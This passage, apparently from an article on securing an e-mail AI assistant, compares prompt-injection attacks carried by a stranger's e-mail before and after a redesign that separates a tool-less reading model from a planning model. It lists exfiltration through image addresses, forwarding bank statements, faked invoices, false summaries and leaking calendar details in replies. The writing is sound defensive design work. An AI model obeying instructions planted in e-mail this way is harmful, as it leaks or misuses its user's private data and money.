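The plumber's invoice still reaches the accountant. The planning model lists the steps: run a search, choose the latest matching message and forward it to the accountant. No model with access to the send tool has to read the invoice.

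The table compares how attacks would fare. It follows from the design and is not the result of a test.

| Attack through a stranger's e-mail | Original assistant | Rebuilt assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the user's bank statements | Can succeed | Fails, because the reading model cannot search or send |
| Hide private data in the address of an image | Can succeed | Fails, because the program loads no images |
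| Delete every message from the bank | Can succeed | Fails, because the user's plan contains no deletion |
| Change the account number on an invoice | Can succeed | Fails if the plumber's real account is in the user's records |
| Imitate the plumber, so that the assistant forwards a fake invoice to the accountant | Can succeed | Can still succeed |
| Make the summary say that a meeting has moved | Can succeed | Can still succeed |

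In the last two cases, the assistant does what the user asked but with false information. The latest message that matches the search can be a fake invoice, which the accountant may then pay. The program can reduce this risk by searching only for mail from the plumber's known address, but that would not help if someone had taken over his account.

An attacker can mislead the user with a false summary even if the reading model has no tools. The model has to write about the e-mail, so an attacker who controls its output can leave out a deadline or invent a request from the user's bank. The user may then do by hand what the assistant was not allowed to do. Showing the sender's address and a link to the original message beside each summary makes a false summary easier to notice. Summarising each message separately also prevents a stranger's e-mail from changing the summary of a message from the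 bank.

Replies are harder to protect than summaries because they often combine a stranger's text with private data. If the landlord asks when the user is free, a model that reads both his e-mail and her calendar could hide details of her appointments in the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that this attack still works in the dual LLM pattern, because the quarantined model can put any data it receives into its answer. A safer program would have the model extract only the proposed time from the e-mail, then use ordinary code to check the calendar and insert "free" or "busy" in a standard reply.

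The user also loses some convenience. She can no longer write "see what the landlord needs and sort it out", because the assistant would have to choose its actions after reading his message. Instead, the reading model could classify the message as one of a few types, such as a request for a document, a date or a payment. The program would show her the type and the original message, and she would then tell the assistant what to do. The extra step in every such task may be worthwhile for payments and documents but tedious for arranging a plumber's visit.
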